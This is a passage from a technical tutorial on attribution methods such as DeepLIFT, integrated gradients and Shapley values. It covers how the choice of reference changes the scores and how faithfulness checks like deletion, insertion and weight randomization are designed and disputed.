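| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
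| (2, 0) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Each row is correct, but compares the input with a different reference. Against (0, 0), the scores show what the two features contributed compared with having neither. Against (1, 0), x₁ has not changed, so x₂ gets all the credit for the output's rise from 2 to 5. Against (2, 0), x₁ is lower by 1, which lowers the output by 2, so x₁'s score is negative.

A classifier often has a natural reference, such as a harmless file for a malware alert. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that a model that predicts a quantity has no such "other" class, and they warn that the choice of reference can distort both the magnitude and the direction of its explanations. Suppose a model forecasts 25 degrees. If the reference is the average conditions for the season, for which the model gives 15 degrees, the scores add up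 to +10. If the reference is yesterday's conditions, for which it gives 28 degrees, they add up to −3. The first reference helps explain why the day will be unusually warm, and the second helps explain why it will be cooler than yesterday.

### Features that match the reference

In both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, a feature's score is a product that includes its difference from its reference value. A feature that equals its reference value therefore scores zero, however strongly the network depends on it. Shapley values also give such a feature a score of zero, because replacing its reference value with its actual value doesn't change the network's output.

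This blind spot matters most for binary features, which match any binary reference either completely or not at all. Suppose a detector's logit is 3a − 2b, where a is 1 if a program records keystrokes and b is 1 if it carries a valid signature. An unsigned program that records keystrokes has a = 1 and b = 0, so its logit is 3.

| Reference | Score for recording keystrokes | Score for the missing signature | Total |
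|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A harmless signed program (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average values (0.1, 0.9) | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

With a reference of zeros, the missing signature scores zero, even though adding one would lower the logit by 2. Such a reference can give credit only to properties the program has. To find out whether the absence of a property caused the alarm, an analyst needs a reference in which that property is present.

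In photographs, the blind spot covers regions that match the reference color. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) describes "baseline blindness" in dark regions, where the pixels barely differ from a black reference. A black dog's coat would score close to zero even if the classifier had used it to recognize the dog.

The blind spot can also be useful. In tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, one example makes the references by shuffling only 25 letters of a 2,000-letter DNA sequence. The other letters match the references and score zero. The remaining scores divide up the part of the prediction that depends on the order of those 25 letters, given everything around them. The zeros elsewhere don't measure importance, and the tutorial warns users not to interpret them.

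### Zeros, means and blurred copies

An input of all zeros is the easiest reference to make, and it works well when zero means absence. In MNIST, all zeros is the empty background, and in a table of system-call counts, it is a program that makes no calls. But the meaning of zero depends on how the software prepares the data. If pixels run from −1 to 1, an array of zeros is a gray image. If the software subtracts each feature's training mean, as Higgs and colleagues did for their test network, an array of zeros is the average input. Gradient times input also implies a reference of zeros, so the meaning of its scores depends on this preparation too.

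Sarpong and Commey consider a zero reference almost always wrong for images, because black is a color that the network can respond to. A black image therefore doesn't represent missing information the way a count of zero represents a missing call.

The data mean suits questions about what makes an input unusual. Each of its features has a typical value, but the combination can be highly atypical. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean ImageNet image is a uniform gray. In the detector above, the mean input has 0.9 of a signature, which no real program has. The mean can also be biased toward one answer. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) reject it for tissue slides because it tends to favor the most common class.

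A blurred copy of the image, used as the reference, keeps the colors and rough layout but removes edges and fine detail. The Kundaje Lab compared blurred and black references on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Object outlines stood out with the blurred reference. The results with the black reference were more confusing, possibly because the network was also responding to color.

A blurred reference can also miss the importance of color, because blurring hardly changes an area of uniform color. The inside of a plain yellow object would score close to zero even if the network relied on the yellow. Clean outlines are therefore partly a result of the reference. A different reference is a better choice when a user suspects that a classifier depends on color.

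### Noise, shuffled sequences and other classes

A reference of random noise doesn't systematically match any region of an image. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* proposes averaging integrated gradients over references whose pixels are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The method needs no training data. As with DeepSHAP, the attributions sum to the difference between the output for the image and the average output over the references.

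Averaging over noise doesn't always remove the blind spot. In a linear model, noise with mean zero gives the same average scores as a single reference of zeros, so a pixel with a value of zero still scores zero. Any improvement has to come from the network's nonlinearity. Noise also doesn't look like a photograph, so the network's output on it may be arbitrary.

DNA analysts closely follow Kundaje Lab's rule by shuffling the input sequence to make the reference. The shuffle breaks up longer motifs but usually preserves the number of times each pair of adjacent letters occurs. Pairs matter because cells often attach methyl groups (small chemical tags) where a C precedes a G. According to tangermeme, an ideal reference is a biologically plausible sequence for which the model does not predict the activity under study.

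To explain why a network predicts one class rather than another, the reference can be an example of the other class. Vu and colleagues do this for tissue slides, which are so large that software cuts them into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers for the classifier. To explain a tumor prediction, they take reference patches from slides without tumors, because a list of zeros might have an unintended meaning for the classifier and random patches might come from the same class as the slide.

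A real example used as the reference brings its content into the comparison. If the reference for a photograph of a dog is one photograph of a cat, pixels along the cat's outline can receive scores because they differ between the two photographs. This is a good reason to use many examples of the other class. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites a similar practice in particle physics, where averaging over background events can give more meaningful attributions than a zero reference.

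Martino and Tschiatschek define the reference by the model's output. They change the actual input in small steps until the prediction approaches equal probability for every class, which they treat as the absence of information. The user doesn't have to decide what a neutral image looks like, but each input now has a different reference. The search may also stop before the prediction is uniform, in which case the scores add up to the difference in output between the actual input and the input where the search stopped. Maximum uncertainty is also only one kind of neutral state. In malware detection, a probability of 50% is suspicious, and an analyst may prefer to compare with a file that the detector classifies as harmless.

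### Averaging over many references

Averages reduce the influence of any one reference. Expected gradients does for integrated gradients what DeepSHAP does for DeepLIFT, usually with samples from the training data as references. Sarpong and Commey write the expected-gradients score of feature i as

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where E is the average over random references x′ and over α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A program can draw a new reference and a new point on the line for every gradient call. With 200 calls, it can sample 200 references instead of following one line in 200 steps. The scores then satisfy completeness only approximately, and the gap shrinks as the number of samples grows.

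Averaging the scores from several references can give a different result from using the average of those references. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, the output is 2. A reference of 0 gives an output of 0 and a score of 2, while a reference of 20 gives an output of 10 and a score of −8. The average score is −3, but using the average reference, 10, gives a score of 2.

The average score of −3 in the example also hides the fact that x raised the output in one comparison and lowered it in the other. In a linear model, a feature whose value equals its average across the references gets an average score of zero, even if it differs from every individual reference. That makes sense for measuring how the input differs from the population, but a user should keep the individual scores to see whether a small average comes from small effects or from large ones that cancel.

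The tangermeme tutorial tests how many shuffles are enough by inserting two identical copies of a ten-letter motif into a random sequence. The network, Beluga, predicts the binding of a protein that recognizes this motif. With a single shuffle, several letters in the second copy scored zero because the shuffle happened to put the same letters in those positions. The two copies' scores became more alike as the number of shuffles rose to 2, 5, 20 and 50, and each increase changed the scores less. The tutorial recommends adding references until the scores settle, and using more for longer sequences.

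The reference set also has to match the question. Attributions computed with references from all the training data show what distinguishes an input from the whole population, including others of its own class, while those computed with references only from harmless files show what distinguishes it from harmless files. Using a hundred references makes the attributions stable, but it doesn't correct for choosing the wrong comparison.

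### Inputs unlike the training data

A network's output on a reference is informative only if the network has learned something about inputs of that kind. Training does not constrain what an image classifier outputs for a black rectangle or what a malware detector outputs for an empty file. This matters because the feature scores sum to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the reference. If a malware detector gives a logit of 4 for a file and 3.5 for a reference of zeros, the scores sum to only 0.5 and cannot explain why the detector classifies the file as malicious.

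Integrated gradients has a further problem because it also uses every point on the line between the reference and the input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a zero reference far outside the training data, so the first part of the average consists of gradients the model never learned from data. Completeness fixes the total attribution, but these gradients can still change how it is divided among the features.

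Using a real input as the reference doesn't fully solve this, because the inputs between it and the actual input can still be unrealistic. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the midpoint between a signed and an unsigned program has half a signature. DeepLIFT with Rescale avoids these intermediate inputs because it runs the network only on the reference and the actual input. But it still depends on the network's activations on the reference, so an implausible reference can distort its scores too.

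Neutral references such as black images tend to look unlike real data, while realistic references have content of their own. Shuffled DNA largely avoids this trade-off because a random-looking sequence can be both plausible and free of the relevant motifs, but there is no obvious equivalent for photographs.

### How much the choice matters in practice

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the reference using ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and 500 ImageNet photographs. They judged the attribution scores by DiffID, which combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and averages the classifier's confidence as they are added. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and averages the confidence again. DiffID is the insertion average minus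 the deletion average, so a higher value is better. In the paper's main comparison, integrated gradients with a black reference image scored 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, for a DiffID of 0.159.

The separate test of references gave these DiffID values:

| Method | Zero image | Mean image | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
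| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The guided version replaces the straight line with a path that first changes the features with the smallest gradients. Kim and colleagues' spectral version adds the large-scale structure of the image before the fine detail.

Replacing the zero image with a blurred copy nearly doubled the result for integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues emphasize that their method varied least across references, but the table also weakens the case for it. Its lead over integrated gradients falls from 0.189 with a zero image to 0.010 with a blurred copy, and the guided version of integrated gradients beats it with a mean image. Most methods in the main comparison, including integrated gradients, used a black image, so much of the gap there may be due to a poor reference for integrated gradients.

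No single reference was best for all three methods. The experiment covers only one network and one measure, and DiffID depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, which can favor some references over others.

Another image study found much smaller differences on one measure. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests twelve references on several measures. For one model, the deletion score was 0.327 with zeros and 0.328 with both a random color and the mean of each color channel. The same model's stability scores, where lower is better, varied more. One rose from 1.1 with zeros to 2.7 with the channel mean and 89.6 with a random color. A reference that barely changes one measure can therefore make another much worse, although a second model showed no such jump.

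Outside images, Šarčević and Frid (2026) found little sensitivity to the choice of reference in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. They trained networks to detect depression from the brain signals of 140 people, half of them patients, and used integrated gradients to rank the 19 electrodes. The ranking stayed largely the same when they replaced a zero signal with a second reference, which the paper describes as Gaussian noise in one place and as specific to each subject in another. However, they had averaged the absolute scores over time and people, so the scores for individual recordings may have varied more than the ranking did.

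The same study shows how a difference in references can be mistaken for a difference between methods. DeepSHAP, with 40 random training samples as references, ranked the electrodes quite differently from the other methods, with rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.44. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method, reached 0.93 with each other. Šarčević and Frid attribute the gap to the assumptions behind Shapley methods. But DeepSHAP also used real recordings as references rather than silence or noise, which could also explain the gap, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

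Evidence for drawing references from the opposite class is thin. Vu and colleagues drew their reference patches from 30 slides. To score the attributions, they started with patches of the opposite class, replaced them with the slide's own patches, highest scores first, and tracked how soon the classifier got the answer right. On breast-cancer slides with a widely used classifier, integrated gradients scored 0.891, the plain gradient 0.893 and their own method 0.950. All the methods that needed a reference used the same patches, so these results do not show whether opposite-class references work better than others. The plain gradient, which uses no reference, did just as well as integrated gradients.

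The choice of shuffled DNA as a reference is based mostly on biological reasoning and on tests with known motifs. The tangermeme tutorial says nobody knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one, and the Kundaje Lab also calls the choice an open problem.

### Settling and reporting the choice

A user can still make a defensible choice in four steps:

1. State the question as a comparison, such as "why did the detector flag this program and not an ordinary signed one?" Then build a reference that differs from the input only in what the question is about, as far as the data allow.
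2. Run the model on the reference and check that the output is what the question assumes. A supposedly harmless reference should get a harmless prediction. With a set of references, check the spread of the outputs as well as their average.
3. Repeat the calculation with a second reference. If it represents the same comparison, such as a new set of shuffles or other harmless programs, the main conclusions should survive, and large changes mean that the set is too small or too varied. If it represents a different comparison, the scores may differ for good reason.
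4. Report the reference together with the scores.

For the third step, the totals will usually differ, so comparing the signs and order of the features makes more sense than comparing the raw scores. Šarčević and Frid used a rank correlation and the overlap between the top features, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two top-five lists with four features in common have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. A comparison between two outputs of one model must use identical references, which in tangermeme means fixing the random seed for the shuffles.

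Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a fault only if researchers don't state which one they used, or present their scores as the only correct ones. Their checklist for studies that use attributions has ten items:

1. the model, its training data and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping, clipping or other change to the scores before display
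3. the reference, or the distribution of references and the number of samples
4. what stands in for an absent feature
5. the path and number of steps, or the sampling strategy and number of samples
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it does not
7. the approximation error, random seeds and variation between runs
8. the result of a check that randomizes the model's weights or training labels
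9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that could affect this use

The third item can take a single sentence. For example, "We shuffled each sequence twenty times, preserving neighboring pairs, with seed 0" would let another researcher reproduce the comparison. "Zero baseline" is too vague, because zero could mean black, gray or the average input.

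## Testing whether the scores reflect the network

Even with a suitable reference, a method can produce scores that have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that checking whether the top features make sense, as analysts often do, proves little. They compared attribution maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. They also trained networks on MNIST with randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize their training images. Integrated gradients for a handwritten 0 still showed the shape of the digit.

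An attribution map that matches human expectations may be less accurate than one that doesn't. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites earlier work in which image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape, so they classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Yet many attribution methods mainly highlight outlines.

Faithfulness is the degree to which scores reflect what the network uses. Nobody knows the right scores for an ordinary trained network, so most tests of faithfulness are indirect. The completeness check finds only errors in the sum of the scores.

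### Deleting and inserting features

Deletion and insertion, which Kim and colleagues used to compare references, are also among the most common tests of attribution methods. For d features, replaced from the highest score down, the deletion score is the average output:

Deletion = (1/d) · [F(top 1 replaced) + F(top 2 replaced) + … + F(all d replaced)]

A low average means the method put influential features first. Insertion restores the features in the same order, so a high average is better. Both tests need a replacement value, which raises the problem of choosing a reference again.

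A linear model is enough to show the effect. Take y = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), where y is 8. The slopes are 3 and 1, but the contributions measured from zero are 3 and 5. Suppose one test replaces features with zero and another uses typical values of 0 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The deletion scores are:

| Order of removal | Methods that give this order | Replace with zero | Replace with typical values |
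|---|---|---|---|
| x₂, then x₁ | Gradient times input; integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| x₁, then x₂ | Plain gradient; integrated gradients from (0, 4) | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The first order does better when inputs are replaced with zeros, and the second does better when they are replaced with typical values, although all four methods describe the model correctly. For a linear model, integrated gradients always gives the best order when its reference is the replacement values. The test therefore checks whether a method's reference matches the replacement values, and a method can do worse just because its user chose a reference that suits a different question.

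*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that when features are replaced with zeros in any linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all achieve the best possible deletion score. So does RISE, which averages the output over many randomly masked copies of the input. The paper also considers a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature instead of replacing it. In this test, the best order for changing the features depends only on the weights, not on the feature values. The paper concludes that the plain gradient is an optimal method here, but the proof contains a sign error. Adding this noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so starting with the lowest weights gives the lowest deletion score. The error doesn't affect the main conclusion that the best order differs between the two tests.

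The researchers found the same instability in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using replacements that included zeros, the mean, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network represented very differently from its training images. Insertion starts from an artificial image, so it favors methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and about 80% of its score came from images closer to the training data.

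No standard replacement solved the problem. Those that removed the most information also produced the least natural images, and the network confidently classified most images that contained only the replacement. A generative model can fill the gaps realistically, but it may restore the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a realistic fill replaces snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose an image optimized to bring the activations before the last layer close to zero. This image removed more information for the same loss of realism, but it must be computed separately for each network.

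DiffID, which Kim and colleagues use to compare references, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, but the result still depends on the choice of replacement. Picard and colleagues computed this difference for twelve methods with ten replacements, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement.

Deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other when both use the same replacement value. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared eleven published methods on two datasets and two networks, replacing pixels with zeros. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score in all four combinations. On ImageNet with VGG16, it scored 0.039 on deletion and 0.098 on insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.102 and 0.453. A likely reason is that integrated gradients ranks scattered pixels highest, so removing a few disrupts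 the whole picture, but restoring a few doesn't produce a recognizable object.

Another test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), trains a new network on the altered images so that they aren't unfamiliar to it. Sixt and colleagues note that integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse on this test than a random ranking. But the retrained network can learn to use whatever features remain, so its accuracy doesn't show what the original network relied on.

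Deletion is still useful for comparing methods used to answer the same question, if the user tries several replacement values and includes a random deletion order as a control. Replacing a binary feature with zero changes nothing if the feature is already zero, and a zero reference has the same limitation. A deletion test that uses zeros on a malware detector therefore can't check the score of a missing signature.

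### Randomizing the weights

If scores reflect what a network has learned, they should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, they replaced the weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compared the new attribution map with the original after each step. They also randomized single layers while keeping the trained weights in the others. In the second test, they trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels until both exceeded 95% accuracy on the training data, then compared their maps.

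"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 and of smaller networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomized, but they also found that the method was insensitive to the later layers.

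For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the maps remained similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

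Multiplying by the input explains the difference. With a reference of zero, a linear model with weights (2, 1, 1) and input (0, 1, 10) gives scores of (0, 1, 10). Random weights of (−1, 2, −1) give (0, 2, −10). The features keep the same order by absolute score, and the feature with zero input still scores zero, but the largest score has changed sign. An image has the same problem when bright pixels dominate the products. DeepLIFT also multiplies by the difference from the reference, so its users should compare signed scores too, although Adebayo and colleagues discussed DeepLIFT without testing it.

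### Why some methods ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and seven other families of methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. They used a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs and two large ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images. Of the eight, only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended properly on the later layers. The basic LRP rule also passed, but the researchers class it with the gradient methods because it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks.

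Most of the failures have a mathematical explanation. Several methods, including a common version of LRP, pass only positive relevance backward, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector toward the same direction.

For example, suppose each layer gives a neuron below it 0.6 of the relevance of one neuron above and 0.4 of the other. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1):

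| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the explanations of two opposite classes are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, where one version of LRP produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph. They also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was at least 0.99 for every method except DeepLIFT and basic LRP.

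DeepLIFT avoids this because positive and negative contributions mix at each weighted sum. A positive contribution can come from a positive weight and a positive contribution in the layer above, or from a negative weight and a negative contribution there. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's maps also stopped depending on the later layers. The experiment shows that DeepLIFT uses information from the whole network, but it doesn't show that DeepLIFT divides the credit correctly.

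### The dispute over randomization

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomization tests are a poor way to rank methods. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomization tests but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on an occlusion test, which replaced patches of the image with blurred copies.

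Part of the problem is the measure of similarity. Many studies use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images and contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated random noise, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero as well. A method that outputs pure noise would therefore do almost as well as possible on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

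Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful method should score that pixel near zero before and after randomization. When they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, smooth areas such as a lake stayed irrelevant. In ResNet-34, which has shortcuts that carry activations past individual layers, randomizing some layers barely changed the outputs, so an explanation similar to the original is correct.

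These objections weaken rankings based on SSIM, but they don't refute the finding that positive-only rules lose information about the class. Neither the mathematical argument nor the experiment with random vectors involves SSIM. Binder and colleagues also accept that good scores should depend on the weights. Five of the six researchers, including Binder, had co-written the original LRP paper. Their occlusion results may depend on using blurred patches.

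Both sets of results could be right. In a photograph with one object, a map that marks the object regardless of class can do well on occlusion tests, because covering the object lowers the prediction. Sixt and colleagues say the failure went unnoticed for so long partly because standard datasets have a single object per image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a related explanation, that such maps show the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input.

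Randomization therefore works better as a pass-or-fail test than as a ranking. A user can randomize the last layer, confirm that the output changed, and compare the signed scores. If the network has several classes, the user can instead explain a different class, which is simpler and leaves the network intact.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a network whose computation they already know. Planting a pattern in the data, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with DNA motifs, is less conclusive because a trained network may use something else to make its predictions. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand, designing each to detect one chemical pattern in a molecule. These networks, which pass information between connected atoms, made no mistakes on millions of molecules from the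 PubChem database, including many chosen to resemble the pattern.

The correct explanation is the set of atoms in the pattern. The researchers tested seven attribution methods on up to 10,000 molecules containing each pattern, or up to 100 for the slowest methods. They counted an explanation as perfect if every atom in the pattern scored higher than every atom outside it. They also checked molecules without the pattern, where no atom should stand out.

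Each network had two versions, one that combined the evidence from the atoms by taking the maximum and one that used a smoother formula that acts as a logical "or". With the maximum, the gradient reaches only one copy of the pattern even if the molecule contains several. Integrated gradients was perfect on every molecule for only one of the 14 patterns with the maximum, but for 11 with the smoother formula. The plain gradient and gradient times input performed very poorly with the smoother formula because of saturation. Sampled Shapley values often ranked some atoms wrongly, especially in large patterns, but improved with more samples.

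Integrated gradients made most of its errors on one pattern, failing on 173 of 1,137 molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced an error to a unit that checks whether a nitrogen atom has at least four carbon neighbors. Each neighbor sends a signal of 1, and the unit subtracts 3 from the total. Integrated gradients multiplies all the input features by α, and each signal is a product of three of them, so the unit outputs

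ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This is zero until α reaches about 0.91 and then rises steeply. Above that point, a stronger signal from any of the four carbons raises the network's output, including the one outside the pattern. Removing that carbon from the real molecule doesn't change the output, because another unit detects nitrogen with three carbon neighbors. The carbon's score comes entirely from impossible molecules whose atoms are only partly present.

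No axiom rules this out. The dummy axiom guarantees a zero score only for features that never affect the output, and this carbon affects it on the unrealistic inputs. Implementation invariance is similarly limited. The researchers built two networks that give identical predictions for every real molecule, yet integrated gradients gave perfect attributions for one and spread its scores over irrelevant atoms for the other. The axiom doesn't apply because the networks differ on the inputs between the reference and the molecule.

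The researchers also built a more conventional network that detects fluorine together with a carbon-oxygen double bond. Integrated gradients produced no perfect explanations for 9,999 molecules. The network represented both oxygen and a missing atom as a list of zeros, so oxygen matched the reference and scored zero. The method also missed the atom next to fluorine. That atom matters to the network only because it is present, whatever its type.

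Matuszek and colleagues warn against using these results to rank methods. Hand-built networks can prove that a failure is possible and reveal its cause, but they can't show how common it is in trained networks. The test also used the absolute values of the scores, so it didn't check their signs, and it didn't include DeepLIFT.

### Agreement between methods

When no correct answer is available, many people compare several methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

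Of the 25, 24 considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They cared more about which features ranked highest (21 people), the signs of those features (19) and their order (18). Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these concerns. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Two top-five lists that share four features have a feature agreement of 0.8, while their overlap as calculated by Šarčević and Frid would be 0.67. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to hold the same position in both lists. If the two lists have the same five features but the first two are swapped, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.6.

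The researchers compared six attribution methods on four datasets with eight models and found that the methods often disagreed for every type of data and model. Sarpong and Commey put the median rank correlation in that study below 0.5. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86% of the answers the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

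One interviewee described two explanations of a rejected loan application. In the first, a past bankruptcy counted toward rejection, and in the second, it counted toward approval. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted under the first explanation but not the second. This shows how easily people judge an explanation by its plausibility, even though a faulty model could have learned the second pattern.

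Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. They may use different references or explain different outputs, and a gradient measures something different from a contribution. Even with the same reference and output, integrated gradients and RevealCancel divide the output of the minimum function differently between its inputs. It makes sense to match the reference and output first, then look at the features whose scores still differ.

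Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that their scores reflect the network. Some methods always agree on certain networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, because their formulas become equivalent there. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes a way to train a model that lets developers control how much the methods disagree. Two methods may agree on such a model because of how it was trained, so their agreement doesn't independently support either one.

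### Checking the route through the network

All the tests so far evaluate scores by the network's output or by comparison with other scores. Zhang and McMillan ask whether the features a method selects produce the prediction in the same way as the original image. To show that the features might not, they built a method that directly optimizes the insertion score. It reached 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.566 for the best of the eleven published methods, but its maps were broken into meaningless fragments.

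They then looked for the internal channels that supported the original prediction, where a channel is one of the pattern detectors in a convolutional layer. In the last block of such layers, they repeatedly switched off the channel whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the probability had fallen below half its original value. They repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off and calculated

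ρ = insertion score without the channels / original insertion score

A high ρ means that the inserted pixels produce the prediction by some other route, an effect called pathway rerouting. For the optimized maps, ρ was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet50, compared with 0.36 to 0.46 for the eight published methods in the main comparison. Switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing, so damage to the network alone does not explain the drop.

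A second check started from a black image, which contains no evidence for any class. On convolutional networks, the optimizer could still make the image produce the requested class in 93% to 100% of attempts. Blocking optimization steps that moved internal activations further from their values on the original image largely prevented this. The strictest version of this constraint reduced the rate to about 0.1%.

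DeepLIFT and integrated gradients don't optimize the insertion score, so they can't exploit it in this way. The experiment matters to their users mainly because it shows that a method can rank first on insertion with misleading maps. Integrated gradients had the least natural internal activations in the main comparison. On VGG16, the cosine similarity between the activations during insertion and those on the original image was 0.26, compared with 0.56 or more for the other published methods. Its insertion score was also low, so the low similarity fits the explanation that scattered pixels don't form a recognizable object and isn't evidence of rerouting.

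The check is limited because switching off channels can put the network in an unnatural state, just as deleting pixels can, and because no threshold separates a good ρ from a bad one. One partly constrained version of the optimizer had an ordinary ρ of 0.42 on VGG16 but still produced the requested class from 95% of black images. On a vision transformer, where the researchers masked image patches instead of channels, the optimized maps had a lower ratio than those of two published methods. An internal check is therefore most useful alongside an output test, when a map makes no sense but has a high insertion score.

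### From symptom to check

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so each check in this table tests only the likeliest one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The scores don't add up to the output difference | An unsupported operation or too few steps | Run the completeness check, then add steps or a missing rule |
| The map is the same for two different classes | The backward rule loses information from later layers | Randomize the last layer and compare signed scores |
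| The outline of the input survives random weights | Multiplication by the input dominates the map | Compare signs as well as sizes |
| The map changes completely under randomization but is also noisy on the trained network | Noise makes the randomization test too easy to pass | Repeat the attribution on slightly altered inputs |
| The best method changes with the replacement value | The replacement matches one method's reference | Use several replacements and a random order |
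| A feature scores high, but removing it changes nothing | Unrealistic inputs between the reference and the input, or another feature that can take its place | Plot its gradient along the line, then remove it together with other features |
| A feature scores zero, but changing it alters the output | It matches the reference, or a cancellation hides it | Try another reference, then RevealCancel or Shapley values |
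| Two methods disagree | Different references, outputs or questions | Match the settings and test both on a small network with a known answer |
| The insertion score is high, but the map is fragmented | The selected pixels produce the prediction by another route | Switch off the channels that supported the original prediction and repeat the test |

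## From contribution scores to if-then rules

Contribution scores explain one prediction at a time. People who audit a network, or want to replace it with something simpler, often need an if-then rule, which is a general statement that any input meeting certain conditions receives a certain prediction. An if-then rule describes what one trained network does. DeepLIFT's propagation rules, such as Rescale and RevealCancel, are instead formulas for passing scores backward through a layer, and they apply to any network with that kind of layer.

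### The same scores for "either" and "both"

The scores for a single input do not determine an if-then rule. Two of the small networks that illustrated DeepLIFT show why. They are the saturated network, 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), and the minimum network, i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). If each input is 0 or 1, the outputs are:

| Input | Saturated network | Minimum network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
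| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| RevealCancel scores at (1, 1), with reference (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The saturated network outputs 1 if either input is 1, and the minimum network outputs 1 only if both are. But RevealCancel gives each input a contribution score of 0.5 in both networks.

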